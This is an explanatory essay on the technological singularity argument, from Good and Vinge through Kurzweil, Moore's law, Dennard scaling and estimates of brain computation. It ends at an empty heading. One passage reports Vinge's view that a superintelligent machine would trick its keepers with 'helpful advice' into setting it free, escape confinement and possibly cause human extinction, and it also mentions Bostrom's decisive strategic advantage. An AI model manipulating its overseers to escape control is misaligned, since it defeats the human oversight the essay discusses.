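# The singularity argument: from Moore's law to superintelligence and unlimited control over matter

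## What the singularity argument claims, step by step

The technological singularity is a supposed future point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast, or too far, for people to predict or direct. The usual argument for expecting one begins with the fact that computers keep getting faster and cheaper, and ends with an intelligence that has practically unlimited power over the physical world. Much has to happen in between, and the people who developed the argument over some sixty years did not all rely on the same steps.

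### From von Neumann to Bostrom

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied it to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue. This is Ulam's summary, though some later writers print it as von Neumann's own words, and it does not mention thinking machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind.

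The idea of machines that design better machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In an early sketch, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and that a small further increase in cost would buy "the baby Newton and better". They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, at which stage science would develop explosively.

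Good (1966) gives the fuller version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a passage that Vinge and many others quote, Good defines this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. Good argues that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

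Vinge linked the term "singularity" to machine intelligence. He used it to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people have to discard their old models of the world. He saw four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his date on the hardware trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

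The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same trend to predict when machines would match the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and he expected cheap machines with the power of a brain in the 2020s. He compared AI's progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination were among the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century if it kept rising at the same rate.

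The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend from computing to technology in general. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* set out the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress speeds itself up, with a new technology taking over whenever an old one reaches its limit. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added dates to the forecast, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept them. He predicts that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025), and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

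In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued from hardware, much as Moravec did. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) focused more on later steps in the argument, including what a superintelligent machine could do and whether anyone could control it. Brundage (2015), in a review, found the book markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

### The five steps

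Put together, these writings yield the following argument.

1. Computing power keeps growing exponentially. The best-known evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The argument needs something slightly wider, namely that price-performance (how much calculation a fixed sum of money buys) will keep multiplying at a steady rate for decades. Kurzweil's charts carry that trend back to the calculating machines of the 1890 US census.

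2. Enough computing power yields human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. The usual method is to estimate how much calculation a brain performs and then to read off the curve in step 1 the year in which a machine will match it. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, stated the premise in one line: the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive.

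3. Human-level AI leads to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain. The main mechanism is recursive self-improvement: AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. If this keeps accelerating until it yields superintelligence, it is an intelligence explosion.

4. Superintelligence brings decisive power. People dominate other animals because they are cleverer, and on this view something far cleverer than people would come to dominate them. The strongest form of the claim is that one actor gains what Bostrom's 2014 book terms a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

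5. That power extends to matter without practical limit. A superintelligence would soon invent what human engineers might need centuries to invent. The standard example is molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of objects by machines that place atoms or molecules exactly where wanted.

Each step starts from the conclusion of the one before, so a person can accept the early steps and reject a later one. Vinge himself described one way the argument could fail partway through. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most of his colleagues believed, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s. The world would then have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

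The idea of superintelligence in step 3 covers more than one kind of mind. Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outperforms the cleverest people in nearly every area, from scientific creativity to social skills and wisdom. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no single person can but are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks in ways people cannot. He doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would produce any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life.

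A separate claim, added to the five steps, is that none of this can be stopped. Vinge held that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country which bans it only lets someone else get it first. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil takes the trend itself as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Someone could accept all five steps and still reject this claim, because they think governments could agree to halt somewhere around step 2.

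### Three shapes of growth

Much of the argument depends on the kind of growth involved, and people often call almost any fast growth "exponential". In exponential growth, a quantity grows by a constant percentage, so each doubling takes the same time. S-shaped growth looks much the same at first but flattens as it nears a ceiling. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives the example of the rabbits that reached Australia, which multiply until food and space run short. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

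The table shows the year in which an invented quantity reaches each size. The quantity starts at 1 and first doubles after ten years.

| Size reached | Exponential | S-shaped, with a ceiling at 20 | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 21 | year 15 |
| 8 | year 30 | year 34 | year 17.5 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 58 | year 18.75 |
| 32 | year 50 | never | year 19.4 |
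| 1,024 | year 100 | never | year 19.98 |

During the first ten years, an observer could hardly tell the three apart. The exponential and S-shaped columns stay close for another decade. In the hyperbolic column, each wait is half as long as the last: ten years, then five, then two and a half. These waits never add up to more than twenty years, so the curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense and does not continue to year 21.

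Kurzweil describes the singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, and he says that the growth rates remain finite. In his account, it looks like a break in history only to people with present-day minds. He grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, and that Moore's law does too, but he argues that a new technology takes over as each old one flattens, so the chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He also reads his data as suggesting a "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The doubling times then get shorter, but the curve still has a finite value at every date.

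An intelligence explosion can take the hyperbolic form. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as capable as the last and needs half as long to build its successor. The waits between generations then shrink as they do in the last column.

### Which authors need which steps

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people kept mashing three different theories into "Singularity paste". He separated them into three schools and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim.

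Yudkowsky assigns Kurzweil to the school of accelerating change. This school observes that people expect the future to bring roughly as much change as the past did, and argues that they expect too little because advances in technology speed up further advances. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can say with fair precision when AI will arrive. This is the school that relies on steps 1 and 2. Moravec is not on Yudkowsky's list, but his timetable belongs here too.

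Yudkowsky calls the second school "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, and names Vinge as its advocate. The school argues that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart. For example, anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play at its level. The argument applies however a superhuman mind comes to exist, and Vinge used the hardware trend only to put a date on it. The strong version is hard to reconcile with steps 4 and 5, which forecast what a superintelligence will be able to do. Kurzweil rejects the strong version because he thinks people are capable of enough abstraction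 to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

The argument of the intelligence explosion school of Good and Yudkowsky depends entirely on step 3. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop is like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, the improvements multiply and the process produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit. Yudkowsky adds that progress need not follow a smooth exponential.

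Good's version does not need Moore's law, and he wrote it before Moore's law existed. His note on the paper, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, dates the first draft to April 1963 and the amended text to May 1964. Gordon Moore made his observation about chips in 1965. Good's argument requires one machine that is better than people at designing machines, and he does not specify whether it comes from cheaper chips, cleverer programs or a very large budget. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar present-day version, in which AI-made improvements in software alone drive the explosion. The second type adds better chip technology, and the third also adds better chip production.

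Yudkowsky thinks the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099 conflicts with the event horizon school's claim that nobody can outguess a superhuman mind. It also conflicts with the intelligence explosion school's claim that progress will by then have far outpaced Moore's law.

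People still use the word "singularity" loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but he described it as one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point. That is accelerating change, which differs considerably from what Good or Vinge had in mind.

### Two endings

Authors who agree on most of the steps can still disagree completely about the outcome, mainly because they differ on who holds the power in step 4.

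In Kurzweil's version, people hold this power because they have merged with the machines. He expects most of civilization's intelligence to become nonbiological, but he regards it as derived from human intelligence and a continuation of it, so "our civilization will remain human". He thinks the superhuman intelligences will look like "transcendent servants" to the people who decline to enhance themselves, and that looking after these people will take only a trivial part of the intelligences' powers.

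In the catastrophic ending, people and machines are on opposite sides. Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He named physical extinction as one possibility and was not sure it was the worst. Human-level minds might survive as components of larger systems, and some of those minds might be so single-minded that a person like that would be put in a mental hospital today.

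He did not expect confinement or rules to prevent this. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also set it free. Rules strict enough to keep a machine safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour.

Vinge also examined the merging route, which he called intelligence amplification, and had hoped to find it clearly safer. He thought it was probably the easier road to superhuman intelligence, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. But one of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made people treat competition as deadly, and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

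## Exponential growth of computing power

Step 1 of the argument holds that the amount of computation a fixed sum of money can buy will grow exponentially for decades. Most people who believe this have Moore's law in mind, but Moore was writing about the narrower question of how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) started from the cost per component. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the chip and its package across more components, but it also makes a defect more likely, so beyond some number the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore estimated that this number had been doubling every year and expected it to keep doing so for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the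 Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from five data points.

The industry had kept up with Moore's projection by 1975, when he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies adopted the schedule as a target and pushed their engineers to meet it. This makes the trend harder to extrapolate, since an industry can give up a target when meeting it becomes too expensive.

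More transistors made computers faster for about thirty years, though this does not happen automatically. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why it worked. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its original size and lower its voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit into the same area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, and each one switches about 1.4 times as fast. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (the charge needed to switch it at a given voltage), the square of the voltage and the switching frequency. That comes to 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half the original power. Twice as many transistors at half the power each give off the same total heat, so the faster chip needs no better cooling. Moore had noticed in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area.

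Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. At very low voltages a transistor does not switch off properly, and the leaking current turns into heat. If the voltage stays the same, the power calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each small transistor then uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and a chip with twice as many of them gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but almost stopped raising clock speeds. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz processor in 2004, and twenty years later its fastest desktop chips reached only about 6 GHz.

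After Dennard scaling ended, chip designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel. This only helps with work that can be divided into parts. Many ordinary programs are hard to divide, but neural network training is well suited to it because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The end of Dennard scaling therefore slowed AI much less than most other software.

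### Kurzweil's longer curve

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and did not think this would matter much. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 machines spanning the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The plot curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. Computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 he thought it was doubling every year.

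He explained this with a small model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers. People gain that knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have, because they use computers to design the next ones. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which gives an ordinary exponential. To get the double exponential, he also assumed that spending on computers grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise from year to year.

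The model does not explain why a new technology should be ready when an old one runs out. Kurzweil relied on his broader law of accelerating returns to explain this. He considers technology an evolutionary process in which each stage provides better tools for the next, and he thinks human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. He also pointed out that a new technology had already replaced an exhausted one at least four times in the history of computing. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to be the sixth technology.

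Four handovers are not many, and the law is supposed to cover far more than computers. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that plenty of technologies have broken the law and that Kurzweil leaves them out. Drug development is a good example. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad cites figures showing that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

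Kurzweil also printed the formula he had fitted to his chart. For 2025 it gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost $7 billion in hardware and could perform 2 × 10^20 operations per second. That is about 3 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000, or 5 × 10^13 in year-2000 dollars, so Kurzweil's curve is too high by a factor of about a thousand. A consumer graphics card performs several times more calculations per dollar than a finished cluster, but this closes little of the gap.

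The growth did continue, however, though it was exponential rather than double exponential. Measured from the 2.5 billion calculations per second that the same formula gives for 2000, price-performance doubled about fourteen times in 25 years, or once every 21 months. Even this rate is somewhat overstated, because AI chips calculate with shorter, less precise numbers than the machines on Kurzweil's chart.

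The forecast missed partly because Kurzweil assumed that Dennard scaling would continue. In 2001 he expected each generation of chips to have twice as many transistors, all running twice as fast, quadrupling computing power every two years. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he still expected each generation to run substantially faster, but clock speeds levelled off at about that time. The sixth technology did not arrive on schedule either. Manufacturers now stack some parts of a chip, memory in particular, but Colossus runs on silicon integrated circuits, the fifth technology on Kurzweil's list.

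### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist and professional forecaster Theodore Modis has been Kurzweil's most persistent critic on this step. His main objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that real growth follows the logistic curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow. The formula is X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. By the time this curve reaches 13% of the ceiling, it differs from the exponential it first resembled by 15%, a difference Modis considers clearly visible.

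Kurzweil says that many technologies are now at the "knee" of their curves, the point where growth starts to look explosive. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, because its apparent position depends on the scale of the graph. He argues that the word can only meaningfully refer to the point when growth begins to seriously affect society. From examples such as American oil production and world population, he concludes that this happens when a quantity reaches roughly 7% to 13% of its eventual ceiling. He therefore estimates that a technology at its knee can grow by a factor of 14 at most.

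Kurzweil relies here on his chain of S-curves. He accepts that matter and energy set a limit to computation, but expects no one to come near it this century. In *There will be no singularity*, Modis (2011) answers that growth is slow between successive S-curves. In his 2012 chapter, he adds that the chain as a whole follows a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling.

Modis is right that a ceiling exists, but he cannot say where it is. When he fitted S-curves to world population, data from the twentieth century gave a ceiling of about 9 billion people, while data since the time of Christ gave 1.75 trillion. The factor of 14 has the same weakness, because it depends on his judgement of when a trend starts to matter.

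His own forecasts have had mixed results. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, more than eleven times as many. Doubling every two years would have meant a 32-fold increase, so growth slowed as he predicted, but later and more gradually. He also thought internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans are now online.

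Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of extrapolating too far. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

### The milestones

Kurzweil's 2005 book plots milestones in the history of life and technology, which come closer and closer together, to show that change in general is accelerating. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, recognised the data because he had collected them himself. He had fourteen lists of milestones and did not think they were good enough for this purpose. One had no dates until he added them, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of these lists as a further list and wrote of fifteen independent sources.

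Modis also objects to the correlation coefficient Kurzweil prints next to each exponential curve as a measure of fit. A steep straight line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated, so a high coefficient does not show that the curve has the right shape.

The more basic problem with the milestones, as Modis himself admits in an afterthought, is that people remember recent events better than distant ones and consider more of them important. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list next to the internet, he wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. A list drawn up in any century would probably show milestones crowding together just before its own date. If so, the pattern results from how people choose milestones and is no evidence about what will happen in 2045.

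Modis made his own forecast from the same data. In an update some twenty years later, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes that the exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none came. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a group of advances that includes AI. This is weak evidence because Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and someone else might well include the deep learning of the 2010s.

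### More researchers for the same doubling

A trend can also hold steady while the effort behind it keeps growing. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. For Moore's law, it takes the growth rate as constant, at one doubling every two years. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that higher pay does not count as more research.

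They found that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of a chip as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by 7% a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling about once a decade. Each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had kept the number of researchers constant, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last, and the wait would have been twice as long after five doublings.

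Not everybody finds this surprising. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper that gave a figure of 25, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. Going from 32 million to 64 million is very different from going from one to two, and it would be odd if both took the same number of people. That is fair, but it also counts against Kurzweil. If we never had a good reason to expect constant effort to produce exponential growth, we have none to expect it in the future.

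Kurzweil could reply that his law already includes rising effort, since he says people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more useful. But in his model, each unit of computation adds the same amount to knowledge throughout the process, so growing expenditure makes his curve bend upwards. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, an eighteenfold increase in effort only kept the curve straight.

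Thorstad calls this situation unsustainable. He must be right in the very long run, because no industry can double its research staff every decade forever unless machines begin to do the research, which is part of step 3. His claim is less certain as a forecast for the next ten or twenty years. An industry can afford 7% more research each year as long as its sales grow as fast, and demand for AI chips has recently made chip sales grow much faster than that.

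### Better chips and bigger budgets

Pilz and colleagues, several of whom work at the research institute Epoch AI, collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They estimate that their data cover 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the trends are more reliable than any single ranking. The table shows how fast the leading systems grew. Growth in performance per dollar is the growth in performance divided by the growth in cost.

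| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit operations per second) | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Power | 2.0× | 12 months |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 28 months |
| Performance per dollar | 1.3× | 30 months |

Training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, grew even faster, by about 4.2 times a year for the largest models. Each year, the leading company-owned machines became 3.0 times as powerful, allowing for the move to less precise arithmetic, and training runs became 1.4 times as long. Multiplied together, these give the 4.2-fold growth.

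The contribution of better chips is easiest to see by comparing Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, with Colossus, the leading one in March 2025.

| | Summit | Colossus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 3.46 × 10^18 | 1.98 × 10^20 | 57 |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2 |
| Operations per second per chip | 1.25 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 7.9 |
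| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 35 |
| Operations per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10^10 | 2.8 × 10^10 | 1.6 |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23 |

Colossus has 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, and each is 7.9 times as fast, so its total computing power is 57 times as great. By this count, half of the growth came from better chips and half from buying more of them. But Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, and Summit about $7,000. In total, Colossus cost 35 times as much and provides only 1.6 times as much computing power per dollar, so by this measure nearly all of the growth came from spending more.

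The comparison probably exaggerates this, since public laboratories tend to get discounts, and Pilz and colleagues say their cost estimates can be off by a factor of three. The yearly trend is more reliable because it draws on 57 leading systems. Computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with spending growing by a factor of 1.9 and computation per dollar by 1.3, so about 70% of the doublings came from larger budgets and 30% from cheaper computation. A buyer's price also includes the chip maker's profit, so competition alone could improve price-performance for a while by reducing that profit.

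Part of the improvement per chip also comes from using shorter numbers, which let a chip do more operations per second. Designers can only repeat this gain a few more times. AI developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, and some systems already run trained models with 4-bit numbers, which leaves very little to cut. Pilz and colleagues estimate the general improvement of AI chips at a fixed precision at 1.28 to 1.38 times a year. This means a doubling every two to three years, which is close to the pace Moore predicted in 1975 or a little slower.

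### Money, electricity and memory

Pilz and colleagues project that if these trends continue, the leading system of June 2026 would cost $14 billion and draw 600 MW. The leading system of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW.

They think the world could produce enough chips. 2 million chips would be between 1% and 27% of a year's output, depending on how fast production grows. Funding also seems feasible. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion, though these sums cover many sites. The buildings for a 9 GW system would add about $90 billion. All of this depends on AI earning enough to justify the investment.

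However, the trend cannot go on for long after 2030. If the cost keeps multiplying by 1.9 each year, the leading system of 2035 would cost about $5 trillion, or a sixth of current annual US GDP. Its power demand, doubling annually, would reach nearly 290 GW, more than half of current average US electricity use.

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main constraint first. They consider 2 GW in 2028 likely to be feasible, but expect serious trouble with permits and equipment at 9 GW, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. No known industrial facility draws several gigawatts. Developers could avoid some of these problems by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. That would reduce the load on each local grid, but not the total electricity used.

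Memory is a less visible limit. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. Adding processors doesn't help without adding more of these stacks. Memory also affects how much of a chip's speed a developer can use, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data. The figures for clusters are theoretical maximums, and Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve about 40% of them.

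If training runs keep getting 1.4 times longer every year, the largest will take 16 months by 2030. That is too long to make sense, because better chips and methods will keep appearing during the run. Once developers stop lengthening runs, clusters will have to grow faster for training compute to keep growing at its current rate.

### Whether this is still Moore's law

Moore's law in the strict sense has slowed, with transistor counts in Nvidia's largest chips now doubling about every three years. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect it to end this decade and that most of the others think it is already over. When it ends depends partly on how much slowing someone will accept before calling it over.

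Step 1 depends on price-performance, which for AI supercomputers still grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The computing power of the leading machines grows much faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year, but mostly because companies are spending more. That growth in spending is not Moore's law and cannot continue for decades. When budgets stop growing, a tenfold increase in computing power will take about eight years instead of two and a half.

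The difference compounds over the decades that the singularity argument covers. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows by a factor of about 4,000 in thirty years. If it doubled every year, the pace that Kurzweil saw in 2001 and expected to speed up further, it would grow by a factor of a billion. Even the factor of 4,000 assumes that chip makers find ways to sustain that pace until the 2050s, and the best evidence for this is their past success.

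Larger budgets have partly made up for the slower pace so far. But Kurzweil's timetable was for computers that cost $1,000, and Colossus cost seven million times as much. Forecasts of when computers will be powerful enough for human-level AI are therefore much earlier if they are based on the world's largest machine rather than an ordinary desktop computer.

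## From computing power to human-level machine intelligence

Step 2 uses the growth in computing power to predict when AI will reach human level. This requires an estimate of how much calculation a brain performs, and a reason to think that a machine with the same computing power will be able to do what a brain does. The estimates are rough, but the largest machines passed most of them years ago, so the argument now depends mainly on whether matching the brain's computing power is enough to match its abilities.

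### How much the brain computes

Moravec started from the retina, because scientists understand it better than most nerve tissue and because robot vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's work therefore comes to

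1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions per second.

Scaling by size is the weakest part of this estimate. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10^12. As a cross-check, he compared the brain with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It had about a thirtieth of the power he ascribed to the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, so a rather different estimate for the brain would fit the comparison just as well.

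Moravec's figure also allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. He admits that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate what thousands of neurons do together.

Counting synapses, the connections between neurons, gives higher numbers. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 operations per second. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

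The most thorough study is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith compared four methods of estimating this, consulted more than 30 experts, and concluded that 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain.

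- The mechanistic method counts what the brain's parts do. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second, and modelling each one might take 1 to 100 operations, so the total lies between 10^13 and 10^17.
- The functional method takes something that computers already do about as well as a piece of the brain and scales it up, as Moravec did.
- The limit method uses physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations than that.
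- The communication method looks at how much information moves between the brain's parts instead of how much calculation goes on inside them.

Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He added that his estimate assumes the right software, which might be very hard to create.

The table compares these figures with Nvidia's B300, one of the main AI chips in data centres in 2026. The B300 can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

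| Estimate | Operations per second | B300 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 0.04 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 0.4 |
| Merkle | 10^16 | 4 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 8 |
| Carlsmith, top of the mechanistic range | 10^17 | 40 |
| Carlsmith, very unlikely to need more | 10^21 | 400,000 |

Speed is only one requirement. Moravec assumed one byte of memory per synapse, or 10^14 bytes for the brain. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, so matching that would take about 350 of them. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* points out that larger computers also use a larger share of their resources to move data, because the number of connections rises faster than the number of processors. There are signs that communication uses a lot of the brain's resources too.

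The mechanistic range alone spans a factor of 10,000. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, that is a difference of about 33 years in when a cheap computer matches the brain. The range hardly matters any more for the largest machines, since Colossus exceeds even the top of it by a factor of 2,000.

Moravec expected the biggest supercomputers to have more than enough power for human-level AI by about 2008, and by his estimate they did. In 2019, the supercomputer Summit had over 30,000 times the power he thought necessary. Human-level AI had not arrived by either date, so computing power alone cannot be sufficient.

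### Running a mind and training one

All these estimates concern the computing power needed to run an existing mind. Creating one by training takes far more. Moravec anticipated this in 1998, when he suggested that supercomputers in a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own processor, would do the learning and then copy the results into many robots.

A language model shows how large the gap has become. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing a token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

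- Writing at five tokens per second, somewhat faster than people talk, takes 2 × 10^11 × 5 = 10^12 operations per second.
- Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

A computer just fast enough to run this model would need about 190,000 years to train it. Colossus is 200,000 times as powerful as one of its chips, so Moravec's factor of 1,000 was much too low.

A brain performing 10^15 operations per second completes about 10^24 by the age of thirty. A 100-day training run on Colossus at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 7 × 10^26, or 700 times as many. If compute were all that mattered, one such run ought to produce a system that has learned considerably more than a thirty-year-old.

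People, however, seem to learn far more from each example. A young adult has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while large models train on trillions. Part of the explanation may be that evolution has already shaped the brain's structure and its ways of learning. But as Moravec notes, the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify every connection, so most of the brain's content has to come from experience.

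### The software objection

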